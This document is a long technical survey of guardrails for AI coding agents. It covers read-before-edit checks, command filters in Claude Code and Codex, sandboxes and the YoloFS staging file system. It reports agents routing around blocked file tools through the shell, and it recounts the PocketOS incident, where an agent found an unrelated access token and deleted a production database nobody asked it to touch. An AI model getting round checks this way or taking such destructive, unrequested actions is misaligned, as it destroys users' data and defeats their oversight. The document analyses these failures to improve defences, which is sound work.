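The weakest premise of a read-before-edit rule is that changes go through the checked tools. In 77 of the 290 reports, a rule on the built-in file tools failed because the agent could do the same thing through the shell. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that could not read a file with the read tool, so they printed it through the shell. Others redirected a command's output into a file they were not allowed to write, or deleted files with a shell command after the harness had blocked the built-in deletion. This is the most common kind of guardrail failure in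 the collection, and it appears in more than half of the 147 reports where a guardrail failed.

Most of these rules were outright prohibitions. If an agent may not touch a file at all, it can reach its goal only by another route. The read-before-edit rule is easier to follow because an agent that skipped a read can comply with one more tool call, usually a quick one. It therefore has little reason to look for a workaround unless it can't comply, for example because the file is too large for the read tool or in an unsupported encoding.

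A larger gap is probably the ordinary use of the shell for editing, when no edit call has been refused first. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a session in which a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project folder. Codex wrote a short shell script that checked that the file existed, replaced the word, and only then printed the matching lines. The result was correct, but the model could write the script without knowing anything else in the file, and there was no edit call for which the harness could require a prior read.

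Fan and colleagues found that, even with file tools available, Mistral-Medium-3.5 sent 40.4% of its workspace actions through the shell on a set of bug-fixing tasks and 71.9% on a set of command-line tasks. These figures include tests and searches, so the share of edits that bypassed the read-before-edit check is unknown.

Because the rule exempts new files, the model could also avoid the read check by deleting a file and recreating it, since no file would exist to read at the time of the write. Anthropic mentions that the model can use this method to replace a file in an unsupported encoding, though the original encoding is lost.

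Extending file rules to the shell has proved difficult. In September 2026, Anthropic withdrew two changes that had applied users' file prohibitions to more shell commands. One had blocked a routine build because the command contained the word "build" and the user had forbidden reading folders with that name. The other had denied commands that the permission checker could not analyse, including an ordinary timed build, which now prompts the user again. A narrower change on 1 October requires the user's approval for shell commands that would write to certain credential files, even if the user has allowed all shell commands. The file tools always refuse to touch these files.

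Moving the read check into the shell would be harder still. Enforcing a prohibition requires only the file's path, but enforcing the read-before-edit rule also requires knowing what the model has received. The experimental file system that Zhong and colleagues built intercepts every file access, whichever program makes it. It could record that a compiler had opened a source file, but not whether any of the text had reached the model.

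Changes made through the shell can also be harder to undo. Claude Code's /rewind command restores files to an earlier state, but it does not cover shell edits. Until 22 October, it did cover in-place edits made with a common text-replacement program, which Claude Code presented as file edits. An optional feature introduced in September includes a list of the changes in a shell command's result, so the model can notice an unintended change, but only after it has happened.

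### What a read adds to exact matching

Suppose a file consists of a passage *o* with text *A* before it and text *B* after it. Replacing *o* with *n* turns *A* + *o* + *B* into *A* + *n* + *B*. If the harness requires *o* to match exactly and only once, the edit removes only *o*, which the model has just quoted, and leaves *A* and *B* unchanged even if the model never received them.

Even without a read, a matching quotation is fairly good evidence that the model's context contains the text it is replacing, perhaps from the user's message or from a compiler error that prints the faulty line. A guessed quotation usually fails to match, which leaves the file unchanged. The exception is a short guess that happens to match part of a longer line, as `port = 80` did.

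In this case, a prior read helps ensure that *n* fits the surrounding text. Suppose the user wants a 60-second timeout for the web server in the earlier configuration file, and the model's context contains only the line `port = 8080`. The model quotes that line and replaces it with the same line followed by `timeout = 60`. The match succeeds, but the section already contained `timeout = 30`, so it now has two timeouts. Depending on the program that reads the file, the result is an error at startup or a setting that silently has no effect.

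The protection that matching gives is different for each kind of change:

| Change | Text the model must quote | What can go wrong without a read |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one passage | The passage, exactly | The new text does not fit its surroundings |
| Replace every occurrence | The repeated text | The edit also changes places the model did not know about |
| Overwrite the whole file | None | Everything in the file can disappear |

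Replacing every occurrence disables the uniqueness test. In the example file, renaming `port` to `listen_port` throughout would correctly change the web server's setting but also rename the database's. The model has quoted the text correctly without accounting for the other places it appears.

The rule matters most when the model overwrites a file, because it doesn't have to quote the text it is replacing and so show that it knows what will be lost. Fan and colleagues' harness requires a full read first "to prevent silent loss of user changes", according to the write tool's description.

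### The exemption for newer models

According to Anthropic, Claude Code currently requires Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models to read an existing file before they edit or overwrite it. Newer models can skip the read if the Read tool is available and reading the file would not require a permission prompt. However, all models must still read a file before overwriting it if it is a Jupyter notebook or if they have received only a first page marked as partial.

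Both conditions concern access, and neither is evidence that the model knows the file's contents. They presumably prevent the tool from editing files the user has not given the agent access to, and ensure that the model can read the file if the text it quotes doesn't match. Within the project folder, an agent can normally read files without a permission prompt, so the exemption covers most of the files it works on.

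A newer model that has received only the first 25,000 tokens of a long file is not allowed to overwrite it, but one that has received none of the file is. This looks odd, because the file is no safer with a model that has seen none of it. The reason for the distinction may be that a model with only the beginning could mistake it for the whole file.

Anthropic's documentation doesn't give a date or reason for the exemption. The exemption can't have had any effect before there was a model newer than Opus 4.6. Anthropic's release notes for September to early November 2026 don't list it as an addition or change, so it probably predates September 2026.

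Anthropic did explain a similar change. Since September 2026, Claude Code by default no longer gives newer models its task-list tools because, according to Anthropic, these models keep track of long jobs without a written checklist and the tools take up space in the context window. The same reasoning would also fit the read exemption, since a compulsory read uses a tool call and up to 25,000 tokens, and a better model should be a better judge of when it needs one. But a misjudgement about reads is more serious, because skipping a necessary read can destroy a file, while working without a needed checklist may lead the model to forget a step.

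The exemption seems reasonable for edits that quote the existing text exactly. The harness still preserves everything outside the quoted passage, and a model that misquotes the passage has to read the file. The main drawback is a poorer fit with the surrounding text, which tests may reveal. The model might also miss instructions that Claude Code would have loaded if the model had read the file.

Overwriting has no such fallback, though some things reduce the risk. A model whose write is refused may turn to the shell, which has no read check, so a more permissive Write tool could keep some changes where /rewind can undo them. Version control can also restore a lost file, but Zhong and colleagues point out that it tracks only selected files, and that the ones users tell it to ignore are often sensitive or very large. Someone also has to notice the loss. Claude Code's terminal sessions now start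 in a mode where a classifier decides most permission prompts, so the user may not see the change before it happens.

On balance, the exemption for overwriting is hard to justify from what Anthropic has published. Keeping the read requirement only for overwrites would add little overhead, because the model is already meant to use the Edit tool for partial changes. Data on how often newer models overwrite files they have not read, and how often users regret it, could change this assessment.

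### Agents with only a shell

The harness enforces the rule when an agent calls the edit tool, so it can't enforce the rule this way if the agent has no file tools. Fan and colleagues tested four models both with a full set of tools and with only the shell for general work. They used SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

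| Model | SWE-bench, all tools | SWE-bench, shell only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2% ($0.03) | 13.5% ($0.14) | 3.4% ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 28.1% ($0.28) | 23.6% ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4% ($1.11) | 44.9% ($2.43) | 50.6% ($1.70) |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4% ($1.72) | 37.1% ($2.22) | 43.8% ($2.75) |

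Without file tools, the largest Nemotron model did better on SWE-bench at about half the cost, while Mistral solved a third fewer tasks. Both differences are statistically significant. On Terminal-Bench, which has far fewer tasks, only the smallest model's drop is significant.

The improvement and the losses don't show whether the read check helps or hurts, because removing the file tools also removed the automatic error reports after each edit and changed the model's instructions. The shell-only instructions still required the model to read an existing file before modifying it, but nothing enforced this.

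Fan and colleagues' explanations have little to do with reading. The smallest model kept requesting tools that no longer existed, which ended 66% of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench. Mistral finished 32.8% of its shell-only runs on SWE-bench without editing any file, compared with 1.2% when it had all the tools. The largest Nemotron model apparently gained from combining several steps in one command. Its median largest edit on SWE-bench grew from 18 lines to 54, and it returned less often to files it had already changed.

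On Terminal-Bench, all four models wrote files in larger pieces when they had only a shell. The share of file-writing actions that created or replaced a file rose from 51% to 76% for the largest Nemotron model and from 28% to 64% for the smallest. These figures include new files, which put no existing content at risk. But a shell-only design still seems to favour replacing whole files, where a prior read matters most, while removing the means to require that read.

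The benchmarks also don't measure damage. They test whether the agent completed its task, and the agent works in a container, a closed environment set up for that one task, where no user is saving changes to the same files. An agent could erase a comment or someone's notes and still pass.

Isolating the rule's effect would take a narrower experiment that keeps the model, tools and instructions the same and only switches the read check on or off. Some tasks would need existing files whose contents the model could not guess, and a simulated user who edits those files while the agent is working. The experiment would measure how much text the agent removed without being asked, and compare that with the extra calls and tokens the check required.

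## Filtering commands by their text

When an agent works through the shell, the harness can still apply a command filter, which judges each command by its text. Zhong and colleagues compared the filters in six products:

| Product | Rules it comes with | Rules users can add |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | About 150 | Wildcard patterns |
| VS Code Copilot | 122 | Regular expressions, but no ask rules |
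| Codex | 120 | Prefixes |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | Regular expressions |
| OpenCode | 10 | Wildcard patterns |
| Cursor | None | Wildcard patterns, for allow rules only |

A wildcard pattern uses an asterisk to stand for any text, a prefix fixes the first words of a command, and a regular expression is a more elaborate pattern. The number of rules is a poor measure of protection, because requiring approval by default is stricter than a long list of rules with gaps. Cursor comes with no rules, but according to Cursor, terminal commands needed the user's approval by default in May 2026.

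### Allow, ask and deny rules

An allow rule lets a matching command run without approval, an ask rule makes the harness get the user's approval first, and a deny rule blocks the command. In Claude Code, where the shell tool is called Bash, a user can write the allow rule `Bash(npm test *)`. It covers `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests, with or without further arguments. A rule with no asterisk covers one exact command.

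A single space in a pattern can change which commands it covers. `Bash(ls *)` covers `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. Without the space, `Bash(ls*)` also covers `lsof`, which lists open files.

Several rules can match the same command. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, however specific the other rules are. A user who denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command of Amazon's cloud tool, therefore can't make an exception for the harmless listing command `aws s3 ls`. This is sometimes inconvenient, but it prevents an allow rule saved in haste from weakening a deny rule.

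One line of shell text often contains several commands. Suppose it has the parts *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. Claude Code then reaches its verdict as follows:

1. If any part matches a deny rule, it blocks the whole line.
2. Otherwise, if any part matches an ask rule, it asks the user.
3. Otherwise, if every part matches an allow rule or belongs to a built-in set of read-only commands, it runs the line.
4. Otherwise, it applies the default for unmatched commands.

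In Manual mode, that default is to ask the user. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most of these commands instead, but a matching ask rule still produces a prompt.

If a deny rule names only the shell tool, without a pattern, Claude Code removes the tool from the model's input, so the model isn't told that the tool exists.

### Allowlists and denylists

An allowlist lets only the commands it names run, while a denylist blocks only the commands it names. If nobody thought of a command when writing the list, an allowlist holds it back and a denylist lets it through.

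Claude Code's rules form an allowlist if the user keeps the default Manual mode and adds a few allow rules, or a denylist if the user allows the whole shell tool and then denies a few commands.

In a 1975 article on protecting information in computers, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. They called this principle "fail-safe defaults" and credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. They argued that a mistake in a scheme that grants permission is easier to discover, because it tends to refuse something legitimate and the person refused soon notices, while a mistake in a scheme that excludes tends to let something through, which ordinary use may never reveal.

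If the user's allowlist omits the project's test command, the coding agent asks for approval the first time it tries to run the tests. The user can approve the command and choose not to be asked again, in which case Claude Code saves an allow rule for later sessions in the same repository. If a denylist omits a command that erases a database, the list doesn't stop the agent from running it, and the user learns of the omission only from the damage, if at all.

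Such gaps are hard to avoid, even for a careful author, because operating systems often ship a large and growing set of shell commands (Chen and Lin, *CmdNeedle*, 2026).

Fail-safe defaults protect against omissions, but an allowlist can still contain a rule that permits too much. As with a gap in a denylist, the command then runs without any sign of the error. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* included the allow rule `Bash(git * main)` in an example configuration. The asterisk matches anything between `git` and `main`, the usual name of a project's principal branch, so the rule permits merging and pushing as well as viewing the history. It also permits git's options, one of which makes git start another program. Claude Code now warns the user at startup about allow rules of this form.

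Rules that users save from a prompt can also be too broad. In the Codex session that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, the user wanted to replace one word in one file, and the prompt offered to stop asking about `sed -i`. That command edits files in place, and a rule for it would presumably cover any file. Claude Code limits this somewhat. It offers to save a rule only if the prompt can show everything the rule would allow, and for a compound command it saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five.

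Some allow rules effectively permit the agent to run anything. For example, a rule that allows every use of a script interpreter lets the agent run scripts that can do whatever the user can. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code drops the rules it recognises as this broad, including blanket access to the shell. Its list of such rules is in effect a denylist, and Anthropic concedes that any such list will be incomplete.

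### How Claude Code matches a command

Suppose a session is in Manual mode and the user has two allow rules. `Bash(npm test *)` covers the test command, and `Edit(reports/**)` covers changes to any file in the project's reports folder. The model requests this command:

```
timeout 60 npm test > reports/test.txt; tail -n 5 reports/test.txt
```

It runs the tests for at most 60 seconds, saves their output in a file and prints the file's last five lines. Anthropic's documentation describes the following checks:

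1. **Splitting.** Claude Code divides the line at the operators that join commands, such as `&&`, `;` and `|`, and at line breaks. Here the semicolon separates the test run from the `tail` command.
2. **Removing wrappers.** A wrapper is a program that runs another command under some condition, such as a time limit. Claude Code removes a fixed set of them before matching, and `timeout` is in the set. What remains of the test run is `npm test`.
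3. **Matching each part.** `npm test` matches the first allow rule. No rule mentions `tail`.
4. **Recognising read-only commands.** The built-in set includes common programs for listing, printing and searching files, and `tail` is one of them. Users can't change the set, but they can add an ask or deny rule for any command in it.
5. **Checking redirect targets.** The `>` sign sends the output to a file. Claude Code checks that file as though the model had edited it directly, and `Edit(reports/**)` covers it. The rule for `npm test` would not have been enough, because it covers only the command.
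6. **Asking when parsing fails.** If Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it asks for approval. It has no difficulty with this one, so the command runs without a prompt.

Small changes to the line lead to other verdicts:

| Change | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add `npm publish` at the end | Ask | No rule covers publishing the package |
| Add `git push` at the end, with a deny rule for `git push` | Block | One denied part blocks the whole line |
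| Save the output outside the project folder | Ask | No edit rule covers the new target |
| Use `watch`, which repeats a command, in place of `timeout` | Ask | Claude Code doesn't remove this wrapper |
| End the line with `&&` and nothing after it | Ask | Claude Code can't parse it |

When a command's form is ambiguous, Claude Code applies restrictions broadly and permissions narrowly. Deny and ask rules also match commands nested inside other commands or inside a loop. If a command begins by setting a variable, which may change how the program behaves, a deny rule matches regardless of the variable, while an allow rule matches only if the variable is on a list of safe ones. Claude Code also applies a project's own deny rules immediately, because they can only restrict, but doesn't apply its allow rules until the user has agreed to trust the folder. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice,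 since a doubtful case usually ends in a prompt.

Wrappers that can run any command are harder to handle. Developers often use them to prepare a project's working environment and then run a command in it. Claude Code doesn't remove these wrappers before matching, so an allow rule with an asterisk after the wrapper's name covers every command that could follow, including deletion. Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each combination of wrapper and inner command, but this is tedious, and users in a hurry will be tempted to use the asterisk instead.

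The read-only set also needs exceptions. Some of its programs have an option that writes or deletes files, so Claude Code asks before running them with an unquoted asterisk. The shell replaces the asterisk with matching file names after Claude Code has checked the command, and one of those names could act as an option. Claude Code also always asks before running a command of more than 10,000 characters, because the command is too long for its analysis to parse.

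Anthropic has added checks as problems emerged. Freitag, a developer and security practitioner, tested Claude Code in August 2025 and found that it ran a file-comparison command without asking for approval, printing the contents of a file he had forbidden it to read. The command presumably needed no approval because it was read-only. When Freitag repeated the test on a newer version that October, Claude Code asked for approval first. More recent versions also check files that a command takes as redirected input and files written by `tee`, which saves a copy of another command's output.

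### Prefix rules in Codex

Codex has a similar filter, but its rules only control which commands may run outside the sandbox. An allow rule therefore lets a command skip the sandbox as well as the prompt. OpenAI's *Rules*, which describes the feature as experimental, lists three possible decisions: allow, prompt and forbidden. When several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision, as Claude Code does.

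Each rule contains a pattern such as `["npm", "test"]`. Codex compares it with the start of the command's argument list, the separate words that the operating system passes to a program. Every word in the pattern must equal the word in the same position, so `["ls"]` can't match `lsof`. This is more precise than matching a string of text, but it depends on word order. In OpenAI's example, a rule for viewing proposed changes on GitHub doesn't match if an option comes between two of the pattern's words.

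A rule can also include examples of commands it should match and commands it should not. Codex tests these examples when it loads the rules, so it can catch a mistake before the rule is needed. This is valuable for forbidden rules, because nothing else would reveal that the pattern fails to match. The tests cover only the cases that the rule's writer thought of.

Codex splits fewer compound commands than Claude Code. It splits a line only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the line contains anything more elaborate, such as a redirect, a variable or a loop, Codex treats the whole line as a single call to the shell. The test command from the previous example has a redirect, so Codex would leave it whole and an allow rule for `["npm", "test"]` would not apply. Even without the redirect, the rule might not apply, because the first part would begin with `timeout`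 and OpenAI's page doesn't describe removing wrappers. The effect is fairly mild, because a command that no rule allows can still run inside the sandbox.

OpenAI calls this treatment conservative, which is true for allow rules, but it may make forbidden rules less conservative. The argument list of an undivided line starts with the name of the shell, so a forbidden pattern for a program inside the line presumably doesn't match. Claude Code's deny rules do apply to commands nested in this way, while Codex relies more on its sandbox.

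### Text and effects

With better parsing, the harness can determine which programs a command names, but not what they will do. Let *c* be the text of a command and *s* the state of everything the command can reach, including files, settings, credentials and remote services. The effect depends on both, so we can write it as *E*(*c*, *s*). A text-only filter computes a verdict *f*(*c*).

Suppose the same command text *c* is harmless in state *s*₁ and destructive in state *s*₂. No choice of patterns solves this, because *f*(*c*) is the same in both states. "Allow" is a miss in *s*₂, "deny" is a false refusal in *s*₁, and "ask" leaves the decision to the user, who often has only the same text to go on.

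An allow rule for `npm test`, for example, permits whatever the project's tests do at the time. npm looks up the project's test script in a settings file and runs it, and the agent may have edited that file or the tests themselves a minute earlier. Few users would want to give up the rule, since running tests is much of what they want from a coding agent.

In practice, filters take a small part of *s* into account. Claude Code works out which file a redirect leads to. It also asks before running a command that changes to another folder and then uses git there, because git can run scripts that belong to that folder. Each of these checks covers one known way the surroundings can change a command's effect.

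Commands that only read can also do harm. `ps`, which lists running programs, can also print their environment variables, and these often hold passwords and access keys. On Windows, opening a file on a network path can send the user's credentials to the computer named in the path. Claude Code asks for approval in both cases.

The opposite problem is that many commands can have the same effect. Denying the usual deletion command doesn't prevent deletion, because other system programs can delete files, and so can a short script in almost any programming language. Overwriting a file with nothing also destroys its contents without deleting the file. A denylist would have to name every such method, including those that use programs the user installs later.

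Zhong and colleagues classify 52 of their 290 reports, about a third of those in which a guardrail failed, as cases of an "effect-blind filter". In some, an agent used a different command to produce an effect that the filter was meant to block. In others, an allowed command did more than the rule's author expected, and attackers used its arguments to write files or run code of their choice. The reports show that both kinds of failure happen outside the laboratory, but not how often.

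When a pattern fails to match a command, the effect depends on whether the rule allows or denies commands. Suppose a user writes a pattern for the arguments of `curl`, a program that sends requests to web addresses, to limit it to addresses on GitHub. Anthropic calls such patterns fragile. The same request can have an option before the address, use another protocol, keep the address in a variable, or reach GitHub through a redirect from another site. Each variation triggers a permission prompt if the pattern is in an allow rule, but if a deny rule uses the same kind of pattern to keep the agent away from an address, the rule fails to block the request.

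Anthropic says a deny or ask rule for a shell command covers the form the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Cursor similarly describes its run modes, which range from a simple allowlist to a classifier, as best-effort guardrails.

A filter's usefulness then depends on what the agent does after a refusal. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish mechanisms that reduce accidents from mechanisms that stop a deliberate attack. They say mechanisms that reduce accidents are often essential, but warn against relying on them when another user is attacking systematically. A deny rule is this kind of mechanism. It stops the model from running the usual form of a command by mistake, and a clear reason in the rejection may be enough to keep the model from trying another way.

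A coding agent doesn't fit neatly on either side of that distinction. It usually isn't trying to cause harm, but it is trying to finish its task, so it may look for a way around a refused command. When Freitag denied the shell command that creates an empty file, Claude Code proposed to create the file with its Write tool. That was harmless and may have been what the user wanted, since the rule blocked a command without including a reason. But an agent can just as easily find another way when the user meant to forbid the effect. A deny rule is therefore useful against a known bad habit, but an effect that would be disastrous even once needs a check on the effect itself.

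### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental businesses. The agent did this with one request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The founder published his account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found that some credentials didn't match and decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database, though nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent searched for an access token to delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but the token also gave access to everything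 else in the account.

The agent then used `curl` in the shell to send a request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The request contained the token, the operation name `volumeDelete`, and the volume's identifier. The API deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the production data, which was lost along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup he could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers were arriving at rental companies that no longer had their bookings.

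Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published its answer, in which the agent cited two written rules. One was never to guess, and the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The other was not to run destructive git commands, such as overwriting shared history, unless the user explicitly requested them. Crane says these rules are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own project rules. The answer is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but better evidence that the rules were in the model's input, at least by the time it wrote the answer.

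The second rule, read literally, applies only to git commands, so a text filter that enforced it as written would have let the agent's `curl` request through. A person would understand that a rule against overwriting history also covers deleting the database, and the agent interpreted it that way in its answer.

Other rules would have matched. The request's text included the program, Railway's address and the name of the operation, so a filter could have recognised any of them:

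| Rule | Result for this request | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Deny destructive git commands | Runs | The request doesn't use git |
| Deny the usual file deletion commands | Runs | The deletion happens on Railway's servers |
| Leave `curl` off the allowlist | Asks | Ordinary downloads also prompt |
| Ask before any request to Railway's API | Asks | Harmless status requests also prompt |
| Deny any command containing `volumeDelete` | Blocks | Someone must know the operation's name beforehand |

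The last two rules also match only if the request appears in the command's own text. If the agent had put the request in a script and run the script, neither rule would have matched.

In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, Cursor lets users add only allow rules, which leaves the third option. Crane doesn't say whether `curl` was on an allowlist, whether he had turned on automatic approval, or whether somebody approved the command. Claude Code doesn't approve `curl` automatically by default either (Anthropic). So an allowlist would probably have produced a prompt even if nobody had foreseen that an agent might delete a volume, while a denylist would have worked only if somebody had.

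The prompt would have shown `volumeDelete` and a long identifier, but not that the volume held production data, that its backups would be deleted too, or how much the token permitted. A careful user might have stopped at the word "delete", but someone who believed the agent was cleaning up staging could reasonably have approved it. The search for the token would have been even harder to catch, because coding agents routinely search files.

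Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Giving the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups appear unavailable. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says tokens for a single project or environment already existed, though he admits that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

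Railway's main fix was to delay deletions made through its API by 48 hours. They had previously taken effect at once, while deletions through the web dashboard could always be undone for 48 hours. The delay applies whether the request comes from `curl`, a script or a person at a keyboard, so it works even when no filter recognises the command.

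## Limiting what a command can affect

Railway's 48-hour delay protects a database because it applies to the deletion itself, no matter which program requests it. Sandboxing and staging give files on the user's own machine similar protection. A sandbox limits which files and network hosts a command can reach. Staging lets the command run but leaves the real files unchanged until the user accepts the result.

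### How a sandbox confines a command

When the shell runs a command, the operating system starts a process, which is a running program. That process can start others, called its children. For example, a build tool may start a compiler and a package installer, and the installer may run scripts. Each process has to request file operations from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks whether the process has permission.

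A sandbox limits what a command can do, however the command is worded. Wiesen, a Codex engineer, writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, which every process descended from it inherits. If a script with a harmless name tries to delete a file outside the permitted folders, the kernel blocks it, just as it would block an explicit deletion command.

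A sandbox limits which files a command may change. Unless the sandbox itself has a flaw, the command can't directly change any other file, however the command is written and whatever state the machine is in. A text filter can't guarantee this because it checks only the command's text. The sandbox doesn't protect the files that the command is allowed to change.

On macOS, Claude Code uses the system's built-in Seatbelt framework. Linux products mostly use Bubblewrap or Landlock. Bubblewrap starts a command with its own view of the file system, which shows only the folders the harness selected beforehand. Landlock is a kernel feature that lets a process permanently give up access to files for itself and its child processes.

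Many users run without either. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, Codex and Cursor sandbox shell commands by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot offer a sandbox that the user has to turn on, and OpenCode has none.

### File and network limits

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes the limits on commands when a Claude Code user turns the sandbox on. A command can write only to the working directory (the folder where the session runs) and its subfolders. It can read almost the whole computer. It can contact only the network hosts that the user has approved. Codex has similar defaults, but it blocks all network access unless the user asks for it.

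Claude Code enforces the network limit through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. All of a command's connections pass through the proxy, which checks the requested host against a list of allowed hosts. The first time a command needs a new host, Claude Code asks the user.

Limits on network access and limits on file access depend on each other. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that a command with unrestricted network access could send the user's SSH keys to a stranger, and a command with unrestricted file access could change the system in ways that give it network access.

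By default, Claude Code lets a sandboxed command read credential files, including those in the SSH key folder, so keeping secrets safe depends heavily on the network limit. The proxy checks a connection's host name but doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't distinguish an ordinary request from one that carries a stolen key. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an earlier version of the documentation, warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can open a path for leaks. Blocking commands from reading the credential folders is much safer, and it causes little trouble for users whose builds don't need those keys.

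The network limit would have protected PocketOS only modestly. The agent's request to Railway would have triggered a prompt for a new host unless somebody had already allowed Railway, which is probable because the company kept its database there. A prompt about a host also gives the user even less information than one that shows the word `volumeDelete`.

Some files inside the working directory need protection too, because a program outside the sandbox may act on them later. Git, for example, can run scripts stored in a project's `.git` folder. This is presumably one reason Codex's Windows sandbox makes that folder and two folders for agent settings read-only, while the rest of the workspace is writable.

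### Tools outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. According to Anthropic, the built-in file tools, hooks and MCP servers (separate programs that give an agent extra tools) run outside it. If the model controls the user's screen, it acts on the real desktop.

A sandbox setting that forbids reading a folder stops a shell command from printing a file there, but the agent's built-in Read tool can still open that file. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for staff and students, says the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything the agent reads.

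Claude Code copies the paths in its permission rules into the sandbox's configuration, so a permission rule against reading a folder applies to both the Read tool and sandboxed commands. A permission rule is therefore the better first step for protecting a folder. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has also offered a setting that blocks the built-in writing tools from any path outside the working directories, which brings them closer to the sandbox's default.

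A sandbox can also be absent without the user noticing. If a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. An organisation that relies on the sandbox can change this default so that Claude Code refuses to start.

### Fewer prompts

A sandbox limits what a command can damage, so approving each command is less necessary. Claude Code has an optional mode that runs sandboxed commands without approval. Deny rules still apply, and a command to delete the user's home directory or a critical system folder still triggers an approval prompt.

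Anthropic reported that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, in the 20 October 2025 post that introduced it. The post doesn't include the number of people or sessions behind this figure, and Anthropic's engineers may not work like other users. A large drop is still plausible because the sandbox is designed to remove prompts, and coding agents do most of their work within the project. Anthropic also described the reduction as safe, but the figure measures how often users were interrupted, not how much damage commands caused.

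In this mode, however, a command can change project files without a prompt even when the user has set the built-in edit tools to ask first. A user who turns on the sandbox to protect the rest of the computer may therefore end up with less supervision of the project.

### Two limits of a sandbox

A workspace sandbox leaves files in the project folder exposed because it lets commands write there. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 58% of the harmful cases with a known scope stayed within the project folder. Another 13% involved secrets, which Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read unless the user forbids it. The remaining 29% harmed system files or the user's other files, which limits on writing are well suited to protect. These percentages are only a rough guide, partly because they include damage done through built-in tools.

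The other limit is that a command fails if it needs something outside the boundary, even when the user would have allowed the access. For example, package managers write to shared folders, and programs look for settings in the home directory. When a command fails this way, the harness may offer to rerun it without the sandbox.

Choosing better boundaries in advance is hard because the access an agent needs depends on the task. Boundaries are also hard to adjust while a command is running. Bubblewrap fixes the visible folders when the command starts, and Landlock can add restrictions to a running process but not remove them. If a build tries to open a forbidden file after ten minutes, the sandbox can't pause the build for the user to approve access. It blocks access, and someone has to change the policy and start the build again.

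### Staging and YoloFS

A sandbox restricts where a command can write, but permitted writes take effect immediately. With staging, the command runs to completion, but its changes reach the real files only after the user or the agent inspects them and the user approves. The user can therefore base the decision on the command's actual effects instead of guessing them from its text.

Zhong and colleagues built their experimental file system, YoloFS, around this idea. It runs inside the Linux kernel, on top of the ordinary file system, and a hook sends each of the agent's shell commands through it. Its three mechanisms are staging, snapshots and what they call progressive permission.

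In simplified form, YoloFS stages an agent's changes by recording them in a table and leaving the real files unchanged. When a command changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and records it in the table. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS marks the path as absent in the table. Later commands see the files as the agent left them because YoloFS checks the table first and uses the real file only if the path has no entry.

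At the end of the session, the user reviews the net changes and either commits, which applies *O* to the real files, or aborts, which discards *O*. The agent cannot commit or abort.

Snapshots do the same for single commands. After each command, YoloFS records the state of *O* and returns a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. If the list contains something unexpected, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can restore them if undoing them was a mistake, and the user can examine what happened.

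Progressive permission covers accesses that nobody could undo. Each path has one of five policies: allow, read-only, ask before writing, ask before any access, or deny. A path without its own policy inherits that of the nearest folder above it. When an access needs the user's approval, the kernel holds the request and denies it if the user doesn't answer in time. The user can save the answer as a rule for that path that applies to every command.

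The malicious build described at the beginning shows the three mechanisms together. In that example, a script hidden in a dependency tries to read the user's SSH key and change the shell configuration:

1. The agent starts the build, and no prompt appears.
2. The script tries to open the SSH key. YoloFS asks before access to the home directory by default, so it suspends the request and shows the user the key's path. The user refuses.
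3. Any files that the script changes go into *O*, and the real ones stay as they were.
4. When the build ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the changes and the refused access. The agent recognises the attack, returns to the previous snapshot and chooses a different dependency.
5. The user reviews the remaining changes and commits them.

Unlike a prompt for the build command, YoloFS's prompt names the key, and few people would want a build script to read that.

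The mechanism is also fast enough for everyday work. In a test that repeatedly changed and rebuilt the Linux kernel, YoloFS took about as long as the ordinary file system, plus 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

### How YoloFS performed
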